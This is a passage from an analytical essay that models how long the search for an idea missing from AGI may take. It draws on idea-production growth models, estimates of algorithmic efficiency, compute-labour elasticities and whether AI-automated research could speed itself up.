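The field also may not have been searching the whole time. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 as research again. If only the research years count, the search since the transformer has lasted about four years instead of nine, and Alexander's rule gives a median wait of four more years. But two of Alexander's five landmarks fall in Sutskever's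 age of scaling, so new ideas can't have stopped completely during those years.

The biggest weakness in the argument is that the next large change may not be the one AGI needs. Deep learning, the transformer, human feedback and chain of thought were all important, but language models still can't learn on the job as people do. Alexander's calculation estimates the wait for a new paradigm of a certain size, which is the wait for the missing idea only if the next such paradigm supplies it.

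Suppose only one large change in three would supply the missing idea. With a constant rate based on all four gaps, the median wait then rises from 10 years to 30, and the ten-year chance falls from 50% to 21%. That is close to the 23% from Davidson's formula with p = 1/20 and a start in 2012. The two methods can therefore give similar results, but this agreement depends on a guess about the share of large changes that would supply the idea.

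### What produced the measured gains

Researchers can choose landmarks with less hindsight by comparing how much computing power an older and a newer method need to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that efficiency across all of training improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives reason to doubt that such a pace means researchers find important new ideas all the time. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. The newsletter suggests that much of the gain came from better data and from a few ideas that help more as models grow.

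Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the second explanation. They wanted to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, but multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

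Then they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend is extended to the computing budgets of 2023, an LSTM would need 352 times as much computing power to match an early transformer.

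The other change that mattered more at large scale corrected how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more data. It contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Multiplied together with the transformer's factor, these give a total of roughly 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. On that measure, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

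By this measure, the years from 2012 to 2023 contain one dominant change of method and one lesser correction. That supports Alexander's decision to count from 2017. The experiments cover only pretraining, so they can't be used to assess the landmarks of 2022 and 2024, learning from human feedback and reasoning at length, which come after it. One dominant change in eleven years is also very weak evidence about the typical gap between such changes.

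The figure of 352 is also uncertain. An earlier version of the work put the total gain at over 20,000 for a somewhat larger computing budget, and Epoch AI objected that this result extrapolated a trend across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with size and that better settings might have narrowed the gap. Their total still leaves a factor of 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained.

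Better data may explain some of the rest. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored each model on ten fairly easy tests. At their largest computing budget, six years of better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, while six years of better model designs reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

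Their comparison starts two years after the transformer, so it shows progress between large changes of method. Much of that progress came from cleaning and selecting text, which needs no missing idea. They warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't treat a rate of efficiency gains as a rate of new ideas.

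Earlier work outside language models found smoother progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. In these fields, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware did, mostly in small steps. If the missing ability can also develop in small steps, there may be no single breakthrough to wait for, and counting the gaps between past changes of method is the wrong way to forecast it. But Grace measured progress on tasks that programs could already do to some extent, and an ability that present methods can't supply may not develop so gradually.

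If the missing idea resembles the transformer, people may fail to recognise it at first. Gundlach and colleagues note that an idea whose benefit grows with scale can look modest or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers may need a lot of computing power to find out that it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their evidence that past progress has brought larger gains at large scales. It also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in the quality of algorithms would not have its full effect until more computing power was available.

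## How research effort turns into discoveries

To work out how the wait for an idea changes when more people or AI systems join the search, a forecaster has to account for research effort, not only years or past breakthroughs. Economists do this with an idea production function, a formula that calculates the rate of progress from research effort and the stock of existing knowledge. Several models of AI research use a version that goes back to Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995).

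### The semi-endogenous growth model

Jones wanted to correct earlier models in which a larger number of researchers made an economy grow faster for good. The record of the industrialised countries contradicted that prediction. In the form that later work uses, his model gives the growth rate of knowledge as

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, which economists measure by its effects, such as how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and machinery. L is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale.

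The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps at any one time. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas are to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time A doubles. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that Paul Romer's 1990 model is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0, in which ideas never get harder to find and a fixed number of researchers keeps growth going forever.

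When β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, so steady growth requires a growing research effort. If L grows at a rate n, the term L^λ grows at λn, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. These changes cancel when A grows at λn/β. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is called the returns to research effort. If r is 2, knowledge grows twice as fast as effort in the long run.

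Economists call this model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on factors outside it. For Jones, these include growth of the population that researchers come from.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. By the time of their study, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

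The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over roughly 45 years, so each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. But r was still very high, because density grew around five times as fast as the number of researchers. Returns to effort can therefore be high even when output per researcher is falling.

The United States economy as a whole has much lower returns. Between 1948 and 2014, its productivity grew by 1.41% a year and its research effort by 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. In their central estimate, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 and get a β of about 3.1 and an r of about 0.32. At that β, a country that doubled its productivity would need almost nine times as many researchers to keep productivity growing at the same rate.

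The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that found the same pattern outside the United States. Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, found considerable agreement, despite a heated debate, that in the data, measured in a particular way, constant research effort does not bring constant proportional progress.

Whether the effort caused the progress is less certain. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full formula to the same American figures and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original estimate. But research effort and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data held only about as much information about λ and β separately as three independent years would. A test of whether λ could be zero, meaning that effort made no difference, gave a p-value of 0.13. More researchers may still have sped up American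 productivity growth, but showing that would take other evidence.

The same gap weakens forecasts for AI. AI labour would shorten the wait for a missing idea only if λ is well above zero for that search, and a high r estimated from two rising curves doesn't establish this.

### Returns to effort in software and AI

The best software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computing it needed to play equally well. They measured effort by the number of test runs per day on the project's shared testing platform. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. With that λ, tripling the number of daily tests raises the rate of progress by a little over half.

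In computer chess, the evidence that effort matters is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but causation may run partly the other way, since people may test more when research looks promising. Quick estimates can also be unreliable. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

For each of four other fields, only a single long-run rate of progress was available. The number of people publishing on the subject served as the measure of effort. These figures were combined with a very vague initial guess for r, with a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5.

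| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

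The intervals are wide, even without accounting for possible errors in the formula or the measure of effort. Each field has only one observation, so nobody can check how well the model fits.

Much of the interest in r comes from arguments about AI that improves itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and more efficient software lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. L then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes θ·A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and slows down if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the evidence suggests this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

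*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is more cautious. Its estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from below 1 to above 1, and it describes the available measures of effort and progress as very imperfect. Epoch AI's interval for language models runs from a twofold to a fiftyfold efficiency gain a year, which alone would make the highest estimate of r almost six times the lowest.

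Even a reliable r would measure efficiency gains, which can't be used to predict when a discovery will add a new ability. The 2020 jump in Stockfish's efficiency, when its developers began to evaluate positions with a small neural network, is closer to such a discovery. The seven years of smooth progress before the jump gave hardly any warning of it. When Erdil and colleagues fitted their model to only those years, the result was close to a model in which jumps never happen.

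To predict the date of a single discovery with the growth model, a forecaster therefore needs an extra assumption about how much research effort the idea requires. The forecaster can assume a known amount or treat the amount as unknown.

### If the idea lies at a fixed distance

Suppose researchers will find the missing idea once A has grown by a certain factor, which puts the idea a distance D ahead on a logarithmic scale. If effort has long grown at a steady rate n, then A grows at λn/β, and the wait is

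D · β / (λn)

In this model, steady growth in the number of researchers makes equally spaced ideas arrive at equal intervals. Without that growth, the intervals would get longer. They shrink only if research effort grows at a faster rate or the ideas lie closer together. Alexander expected growing numbers of researchers to bring the next paradigm sooner than his rule suggests, but steady growth alone would not do that here.

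Sample efficiency is one of the few candidates for a missing ability where the gap can be measured. For language, it is a factor of ten thousand to a million. If the data that language models need halved every 11 months, as it did in reinforcement learning, the gap would close in 12 to 18 years. But reinforcement learning achieved that rate while its number of authors was growing extremely fast. With r at 1.58 and effort growing at 0.2 a year (about 22%, because growth rates here compound continuously), closing the gap would take 29 to 44 years. This is only an illustration, because progress at learning games may not carry over to language, and the missing idea may be needed precisely because smooth progress stops before the gap closes.

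Suppose that AI help suddenly multiplies research effort by k, after which effort grows at rate n as before. From then on, effort is always at the level it would otherwise have reached ln(k)/n years later, but the field lacks the knowledge it would have gained in those years. The sudden rise can therefore bring the discovery forward by at most ln(k)/n years, whatever the values of λ and β. If effort triples and n = 0.2, the limit is 5.5 years.

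The table shows how much of that saving a search actually gets. The column for λ = 0.4 uses roughly the value for Stockfish.

| Wait without AI help | With three times the effort, λ = 1 | With three times the effort, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 years | 5.7 years | 7.3 years |
| 20 years | 14.7 years | 15.8 years |
| 40 years | 34.5 years | 34.8 years |

A short wait falls by more than half if λ is 1, but a 40-year wait falls by only about a seventh. In the earlier example, a threefold speed-up throughout the search cut the wait from 13.5 years to 4.5. Under this table's assumptions, with λ = 1, the same wait would fall only to 8.6 years.

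Faster growth shortens long waits more than short ones. If the growth rate n doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and λ is 1, a 20-year wait falls to just under 12 years and a 40-year wait to about 22. An AI workforce that keeps expanding could therefore matter much more than a large one-time improvement in productivity.

### If nobody knows how much effort the idea requires

For most missing ideas, nobody can measure D. A forecaster can instead apply Alexander's rule to effort, and treat the present as a random point in the total effort the search will take. Let E0 be all the effort so far. The chance that the idea is still missing when the total reaches E is then

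E0 / E

Each doubling of total effort therefore has a 50% chance of producing the idea if nobody has found it yet. If total effort E grows from E0 at a steady rate g, then E = E0·e^(gt), and the chance that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−gt), which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of g.

The hazard rate stays constant because two changes cancel. Each failure makes the idea look harder to find, so the chance of success per unit of effort falls in proportion to 1/E, where E is the total effort so far. But the effort spent in a year rises in proportion to E. Alexander applies the same rule to years instead of effort, so only the first change is present and the hazard rate falls.

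The median wait is the time total effort takes to double. It is 14 years if g is 0.05, about the growth rate of research effort in the American productivity data, and 3.5 years if g is 0.2, a little below the growth rate of testing for Stockfish. The 90th percentiles are 46 years and 11.5 years. The 5% annual chance of discovery in the opening examples is roughly what this rule gives for a field growing by 5% a year.

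If AI triples annual effort overnight, the hazard rate triples at first. It then falls back towards g as total effort grows faster and continued failure counts for more. With g at 0.2, the rate starts at 0.6 and falls to about 0.32 after three years.

| | Median wait | With three times the effort | 90th percentile | With three times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.05 | 13.9 years | 5.8 years | 46 years | 28 years |
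| g = 0.2 | 3.5 years | 1.4 years | 11.5 years | 6.9 years |

The median falls by almost 60% in both rows, which is much closer to the two-thirds cut one might expect from a threefold speed-up. Faster growth in annual effort helps less here. Doubling the growth rate from 0.2 to 0.4 only cuts the median from 3.5 years to 2.7, because the extra effort has little time to build up.

### Why the two calculations disagree

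When λ is 1, both calculations describe the same process. In steady growth, A^β rises in proportion to total effort, so a distance in the logarithm of A corresponds to a distance in the logarithm of effort. The unknown-effort rule just spreads its probability over many possible distances, most of it close to the present. It gives a 50% chance that finding the idea will take less than one more doubling of effort, and a 90% chance that it will take less than ten times the effort so far in total.

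With effort growing at a rate of 0.2 a year, an idea 20 years away requires 55 times the effort so far. Under the unknown-effort rule, the probability that an idea is at least that hard is under 2%. Two people who expect waits of 20 years and 3.5 years can therefore agree about how research works and disagree only about how hard the idea is. The idea's difficulty also determines how much a sudden threefold rise in effort would help.

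When effort grows steadily, the rule's forecast of the remaining wait never changes. With g = 0.2, the median wait stays at 3.5 years until somebody finds the idea, so if the idea is far away, nearly all of these forecasts will be too early.

AGI itself is a hard test of the rule that each doubling of total effort has even odds of success. If effort grew by 11% a year from 1956, as Davidson assumed, total effort had risen about 800-fold by 2020, and the rule would have given AGI a chance of about 1 in 800 of still being missing by then. This suggests that even odds per doubling are too high for something this hard, though one failure can't refute a rule about probabilities, and AGI probably takes many ideas. For a single idea sought since 2012, with effort growing at a rate of 0.2 a year, the rule would have given a 6% chance that the idea was still missing in 2026.

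Davidson's central case for AGI gives a much lower chance, 1 in 300, for a first year in which effort grows by 4.3%. The unknown-effort rule gives about 1 in 25 for the same growth. That is close to the 1 in 20 tried earlier for a single idea, but it doesn't fall with further failures.

A forecaster can keep the form of the rule and choose lower odds. If each doubling has a 20% chance of producing the idea, the median wait is 43 years if g is 0.05 and 10.8 years if g is 0.2. A sudden threefold rise in effort would cut the 10.8 years to 6.3. The odds per doubling are still a judgement, but they are easier to discuss than a distance on a scale of knowledge, because past searches of known length can at least suggest a plausible range.

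### Effort spent on other ideas

The main objection to both calculations is that the missing idea may lie outside the approach that gets most of the field's effort. If LeCun is right that researchers are all working on the same approach, measured effort greatly overstates the effort spent looking for the idea.

Overstating the relevant research effort by a constant factor doesn't change the unknown-effort rule's forecast. If one hundredth of all AI research has always been relevant, counting all of it makes both E0 and E a hundred times too large but leaves their ratio the same. The forecast does change if the relevant share changes over time. Suppose the amount of work on alternatives has stayed flat since 2012 while everything else grew. The cumulative effort from those 14 years would take another 14 years to double, so the median wait would be 14 years, compared with 3.5 years if effort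 grew at a rate of 0.2 per year.

Published data don't settle which growth rate to use for research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort can grow far faster than a broad one when a field is new, because it starts from a lower base. For a chess program, one could count the people who work on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. For continual learning, the choice between a narrow and a broad measure could move the forecast by a decade.

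The objection is more damaging to the fixed-distance calculation, which assumes that progress in general brings researchers closer to the idea. If the idea belongs to a different line of work, efficiency gains in language models don't bring researchers closer to it, and nobody can place it on that scale.

Defenders of the broad measure reply that general tools, talent and computing power carry over from one problem to another. Inventions often depend on research that had another purpose. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study but gave up because it drew on too many kinds of research, from electric generators to LEDs, for them to decide which to count. Stockfish's jump in playing strength in 2020 likewise came from neural networks, which owed little to the years of testing chess programs.

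Even a little carry-over from the main field can make a large difference when that field is much bigger than the search for alternatives. Suppose work on alternatives has been flat since 2012, while the rest of AI research is now a hundred times as large and grows at a rate of 0.2 a year. If 1% of that other research helps the search, the relevant effort per year doubles and is no longer flat but growing. The median wait under the unknown-effort rule then drops from 14 years to just over six.

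How much carries over probably depends on the resource. Programming tools and chips are useful for almost any approach to AI, although the compute available for experiments is also a limit. Talent is harder to transfer, because researchers who trained by working on language models may share assumptions about what is worth trying. If they all make the same mistake about where to look, adding more researchers who share it helps the search very little. Erdil and colleagues model a similar difference between research projects that succeed or fail independently and projects that succeed or fail together, and find that the choice substantially changes their estimates of λ and β.

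## How far AI labour can shorten the search

A speed-up shortens a search by fitting more than a year of today's research into each calendar year. Suppose the search would take W years at today's pace. Let m(t) be the pace of research after t years as a multiple of today's, so that m starts at 1. The actual wait T is the solution of

∫₀ᵀ m(t) dt = W

The left side adds up all the research done by time T, in years of work at today's pace. If m doubles every three years, a search that would take 20 years at today's pace takes about 7.5. If m doubles over the first three years and then stays at 2, 4.3 years' worth of work is done in those three years. The remaining 15.7 years' worth takes another 7.8 years, so the whole search takes about 10.8 years.

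The formula also converts a whole distribution, because it maps each percentile of W to the same percentile of T. The table includes the median of 13.5 years and the 90th percentiles of 45 and 120 years from the opening examples.

| Wait at today's pace | m doubles every three years without limit | m stops at 5 | m stops at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 13.5 years | 6.1 years | 6.1 years | 7.6 years |
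| 20 years | 7.5 years | 7.5 years | 10.8 years |
| 45 years | 10.5 years | 12.5 years | 23 years |
| 120 years | 14.5 years | 27.5 years | 61 years |

A limit on m greatly affects long searches but hardly affects short ones, which end before or soon after m reaches the limit. If m grows without limit, the heavy tail almost disappears, but only because research would by then be running at 29 times today's pace.

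All these figures assume no diminishing returns, meaning that a year's worth of work makes the same progress towards the idea however quickly people and AI do it. In the growth model described earlier, tripling the effort cut a 20-year wait only to 14.7 years.

### Work that AI does not speed up

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work go s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole then goes

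1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With s = 10, this is 1.8 if f is 0.5 and 5.3 if f is 0.9. Even if AI did its share instantly, the totals would be only 2 and 10.

Better AI can raise s, f or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both effects in a model where better technology lets AI do more research with the same computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect soon matters more. Starting from f = 0.5 and s = 10, doubling s raises the total speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.9, while halving the part that AI can't speed up raises it to 3.1.

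The formula somewhat underestimates how much AI labour can shorten the search, because it keeps the mix of work fixed. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers can write much more of it, for example to analyse each experiment more thoroughly and so run fewer experiments.

Researchers will spend some of the remaining time waiting for experiments to finish. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill object that standard growth models allow almost instantaneous progress with enough researchers, although some discoveries may have to come in sequence. If finding an idea took twenty three-month experiments, each depending on the result of the one before, the search would last at least five years however many AI researchers worked on it.

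### Labour and experiment compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If L is research labour, by people or AI, K is experiment compute, and both are multiples of today's amounts, research effort is

R = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute matters today. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for effort to grow without limit. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling for any fixed amount of compute.

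With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to the one for partial automation with f = 0.5. Ten times the labour multiplies effort by 1.8, and unlimited labour only doubles it. The table gives results for other elasticities, with compute held at today's level.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with ten times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Ceiling if compute has two-thirds of the weight |
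|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 3.2 | none | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | none | none |

The elasticity makes only a moderate difference when AI multiplies labour by ten, but an enormous one for much larger workforces. The weight on compute, a, also matters. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending at leading companies, and a should be close to that share for a firm that spends its money well. At that weight, even with σ = 1, ten times the labour would only slightly more than double research effort.

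Estimates from the rest of the economy suggest fairly strong limits. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* reports values of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, or elasticities from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply ceilings from about 2 to 100. An elasticity estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI had used in this debate, implies a ceiling of about 6.

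Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply labour by thousands or more. They also cover only the effect of adding workers, but AI workers might be cleverer and faster too. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Davidson also points out that, unlike a washing-machine factory, AI research could use abundant labour to design better experiments, run them at smaller scales and stop the unpromising ones early. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

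A commenter on the post tried to test against history the idea that compute and labour have a low elasticity of substitution. Over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and frontier labour by perhaps three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a severe bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Davidson accepted this as an argument against the simple formula. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because he guessed that number had fallen slightly.

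Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per researcher. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when the relative price of researchers rises by 1%. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

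Their second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of compute. The largest training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

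The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This means that the number of possible near-frontier experiments never changes in the second version, and they warn that that version's result could be badly wrong.

The one-third figure comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the company used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, and a constant error would not change the elasticity. But when the figure for one company in one year is this uncertain, nobody can be confident about the trend over eleven years.

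The first estimate is also fragile, falling from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute another way. Even then, the ceiling would be above 300 with equal weights, too high to matter for a search of a few decades. Ho and Whitfill propose replacing this kind of inference with experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover.

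### How much compute past ideas needed

A more direct approach is to look at what it took to develop particular ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

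About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training used, or with eight H100s, which are widely used AI chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could do in about 11 hours at its rated speed.

These figures leave out failed experiments and any later work to confirm that an idea held up at scale, so finding the ideas took more computation than the figures show. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the typical amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 operations, which is still only a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in 2025.

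Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached the less encouraging conclusion that major advances need a lot of compute to develop and validate. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab sorted innovations by whether their benefits appear in small models. Three that do, tested together on a model with 165 million parameters, cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 3.5. For the transformer, whose benefits do not appear in small models, published estimates of this factor are 10 to 50 at large scale. He infers the need for compute from his estimate that innovations of this second kind account for perhaps 99% of all the gains.

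Barnett and Josephson disagree less than it seems, because finding an idea, proving its worth and getting its full benefit can take very different amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but it was already visible in the small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. They estimated from fitted curves that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is a better example of an idea whose value is hard to see in small experiments. Josephson notes that its inventors tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not yet a serious constraint, and that its value became clear only later.

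Davidson argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many ideas that only work at scale.

None of these studies directly tests whether searching for a new method needs less compute than improving a frontier model, but there are reasons to expect that it does for some missing abilities. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each word. A model with 100 million parameters that learned from 100 million words, roughly the upper end of what a child hears in early development, would need 6 × 10^16 operations. One H100 could do that in about a minute at its rated speed. If the missing idea is a way to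 learn language from as little data as a child, researchers could test thousands of candidates with little compute. A method that matched a model trained on ten thousand times as much text would be hard to overlook.

Continual learning may take more compute and time to test. Testing whether a system can learn a profession on the job requires a model that is already capable enough to start the job, and may require watching it for weeks. A method that works in a small model could also fail in a large one. The pessimistic estimates of the elasticity are more relevant for this kind of idea.

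A shortage of compute could change which ideas researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past innovations may have favoured large scales because companies were growing their training runs and had little reason to look for anything else. With compute fixed, AI researchers might concentrate on methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

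A company can also move compute between projects. If the search for a missing idea gets 1% of the company's experiment compute, the company can raise that share to 10% without buying more chips. With ten times the labour as well, research effort on the search would rise tenfold, whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. A fixed supply of compute therefore limits a small search much less than it limits AI research as a whole.

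### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The speed-up m(t) can keep growing because companies hire more people and buy more chips, or because better AI produces still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the second process could carry on alone. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in staff or compute. This happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

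1. The return to research, which is the r of the growth model.
2. The increase in research effort from more capable AI.
3. The increase in AI capabilities from more efficient algorithms.

They set the first factor to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. For the third, they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and assume that more efficient algorithms help as much as more compute does. Models gained about 6.5 points on the index for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

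There is almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, so the estimate uses a rough substitute. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

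Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity at their own tasks. Total research effort rises by less because it also depends on compute. If the true gain were twofold, the result would be about 4% per point. However, they expect the effect of each point to be growing.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research inputs still grow threefold, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

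Two of the researchers, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) agrees that the gains so far are below the threshold, but says that newer systems are probably approaching it and that the evidence on compute bottlenecks is mixed.

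An acceleration can shorten the wait for a missing idea without being self-sustaining. If the search sped up to three times its original pace and stayed there, a long search would take little more than a third as long. In August 2025, however, forecasters in a METR pilot study thought a threefold speed-up unlikely by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by then, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 8%.

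The larger uncertainty is whether faster algorithmic progress would include finding the missing idea. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If the system's total compute is the sum of what the two use, and they start out equal, reducing the first one's compute to zero only halves the total. Progress would be fast at first and then stall until somebody improved the other algorithm.

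They suspect that AI will help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. An experiment by METR gives this some support. AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly.

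AI agents might therefore raise measured efficiency quickly while contributing little to the breakthroughs that would let a model learn efficiently in new surroundings. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe how work on measured efficiency could lead to such a breakthrough. An AI system trying only to improve a benchmark score might come across a highly sample-efficient algorithm that updates a model's weights while the model is in use.

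## Models that automate research task by task

The speed-ups used so far were assumed, but Davidson (2023) calculates one in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He divides all cognitive work into small tasks, lets AI take over more of them as training runs grow, and counts the AI's labour as extra research. He wanted to know how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by what people earned from them in 2020) to automating all of them. The same calculation gives a date for AGI.

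### One turn of Davidson's loop

This model's only measure of progress is the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent.

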